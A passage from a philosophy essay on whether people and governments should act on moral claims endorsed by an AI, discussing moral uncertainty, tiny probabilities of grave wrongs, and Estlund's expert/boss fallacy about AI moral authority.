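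In other cases, acting on the claim would mean doing serious harm. Suppose a river is about to flood a town and injure 1,100 people, and officials could divert it to another town, where it would injure 1,000. An AI concludes that they should, because causing an injury is no worse than allowing one. If the AI is right, leaving the river alone means 100 more injuries than necessary, but if it is wrong, diverting the river means wrongly injuring 1,000 people who were safe. MacAskill and colleagues say that in a similar choice, doing the harm would be reckless even for someone who leaned slightly towards the view that permits it.

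If the officials are only 27% sure of the AI's claim, they should clearly leave the river alone. If they count wrongly leaving it alone as 100 and wrongly diverting it as 1,000, they would have to be about 91% sure before diverting it. In the table, an AI that let through one false claim in a hundred would not make them that sure if they had given the claim a 2% chance beforehand.

So the woman can reasonably use "eating fish is wrong" as a working assumption in restaurants, but the officials should not use the AI's claim about the flood, even though the two claims are equally probable. Bratman (1992), in *Practical reasoning and acceptance in a context*, argues more generally that practical pressures can make it reasonable to accept something in one context and not in another.

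### Tiny chances of enormous wrongs

Multiplying probabilities by stakes can also give absurd results. MacAskill and colleagues describe Doug, who can save ten people by telling a lie that mildly harms someone. He is 99% sure that he should tell it, but he gives a 1% chance to the view that lying is wrong whatever the consequences. If that view makes lying infinitely bad, then even a 1% chance that it is true outweighs ten lives, and so would a billionth of 1%.

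Doug should also give some tiny chance to the view that letting the ten people die is infinitely wrong. Both options then carry a chance of infinite wrong, so the calculation gives no answer. MacAskill and colleagues admit that the same would happen with every decision anyone makes.

They point out that ordinary uncertainty raises the same problem, since there is some chance that going to church leads to an infinitely good heaven, and they think nobody has fully solved that version either. They also suggest that absolutist views may only rank actions, without implying that lying is worse than letting people die by any particular amount. In that case, there would be no infinite wrong to outweigh every other consideration.

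This helps with Doug, but the problem also arises when the stakes are finite. Suppose an AI affirms that a bacterium matters as much as a person. The woman thought the chance of this was one in a million, and the AI's word raises it to about 18 in a million. If washing her hands kills a million bacteria, she should consider that as bad as killing 18 people. Even without the AI's word, she should have considered it as bad as killing one.

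She should probably keep washing her hands. Nobody can tell whether a strange moral claim deserves a probability of one in a million or one in a trillion, and her decision depends on which is right. The AI may also be less reliable about such claims than about ordinary ones, especially if its training rewarded it for striking conclusions. If so, its endorsement should raise a strange claim's probability by less.

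These replies give her a reason to ignore the calculation when it depends on a tiny probability that she has more or less made up, but not when it depends on a 27% chance that eating fish is wrong.

Another objection is that acting on moral risks demands too much. Most people should give some credence to Peter Singer's view that failing to give to the very poor is as bad as walking past a drowning child, so they might have to give away much of their income. MacAskill and colleagues reply that this objection counts demandingness twice, because a view's being too demanding is already a reason to think it less likely to be true.

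### Being right and being in charge

If the woman becomes almost certain that eating fish is wrong, she may stop eating it, but she still needs a reason to think that anyone may make her neighbours stop.

The political philosopher David Estlund calls inferring authority from expertise the expert/boss fallacy. In *Epistemic Proceduralism and Democratic Authority*, he grants that some political decisions are better than others and that some people know better than others what should be done. He denies that those people therefore have authority over everyone else, most of whom have never consented to it. In a 2006 Cato Unbound debate with the economist Bryan Caplan, he asked, "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?"

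Estlund asks what would follow if knowing best were enough to give someone the right to rule. To find out whether Catholics had that right, people would only need to decide whether Catholicism was true, and if Catholics were powerful enough, only they would have to decide.

In his view, expertise justifies authority only if people can generally accept the claim to expertise. These people include many who are reasonable but mistaken, though not those with crazy or vicious views. Similarly, others think the people who live under rules must have reason to accept the rules themselves.

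An AI's claim to moral expertise would have trouble meeting Estlund's condition. He argues that well-educated voters might share some trait that narrows their moral vision, and that reasonable citizens could worry about this even after researchers had controlled for race, class, gender and religion. Citizens could reasonably have the same worry about an AI, whose moral opinions may come partly from a small group of raters. If nobody can follow the AI's reasoning, reading it would not settle the worry.

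Caplan replied in *The Circularity of General Acceptability?* (Cato Unbound, 2006) that "because I know best" is a much more satisfactory answer than "because there are more of us", and that Estlund's appeal to general acceptability seemed very close to a circular defence of democracy. Jason Brennan agrees with Estlund that knowing more does not entitle anyone to rule, but thinks that ignorance can disqualify people from ruling others. *Epistocracy and the Anti-Authority Tenet* summarizes his view that rule by the well-informed would at least be less unjust than giving everyone a vote.

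A more pressing reply is that refusing better moral advice also harms people. Suppose a country's rules for allocating donated kidneys are unfair, and an AI with an excellent record proposes fairer ones that would save 200 people a year. Officials reject them because nobody can follow the AI's reasoning. The 200 people who die each year as a result could complain that the existing rules are also imposed on them, and that nobody has justified those rules to them either.

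This seems right, and it means that officials can't avoid the problem by doing nothing. But it doesn't give the AI authority. On Estlund's view, authority belongs to a procedure that people can generally accept and that does reasonably well at avoiding disasters such as famine and war. A legislature could vote for the AI's kidney rules, or vote to follow its advice on kidneys for five years and then review the results. Patients would live under rules that some of them could not understand, but they could campaign against those rules and vote out the people who chose them.

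The legislators would also need to know how often the AI is wrong. If they banned everything the AI in the first calculation condemned, 490 of the 670 bans would forbid something harmless. A person who gives up 490 harmless things on bad advice mostly wastes her own time, but a government that bans them wrongs everybody who wanted to do them.

Legislators can also take precautions that impose little burden and do not require people to live by the disputed claim. They could fund research on whether fish feel pain, or require farms to stun fish before killing them. Many people who enjoy eating fish would accept a stunning requirement, because they already think it is wrong to hurt animals for no good reason.
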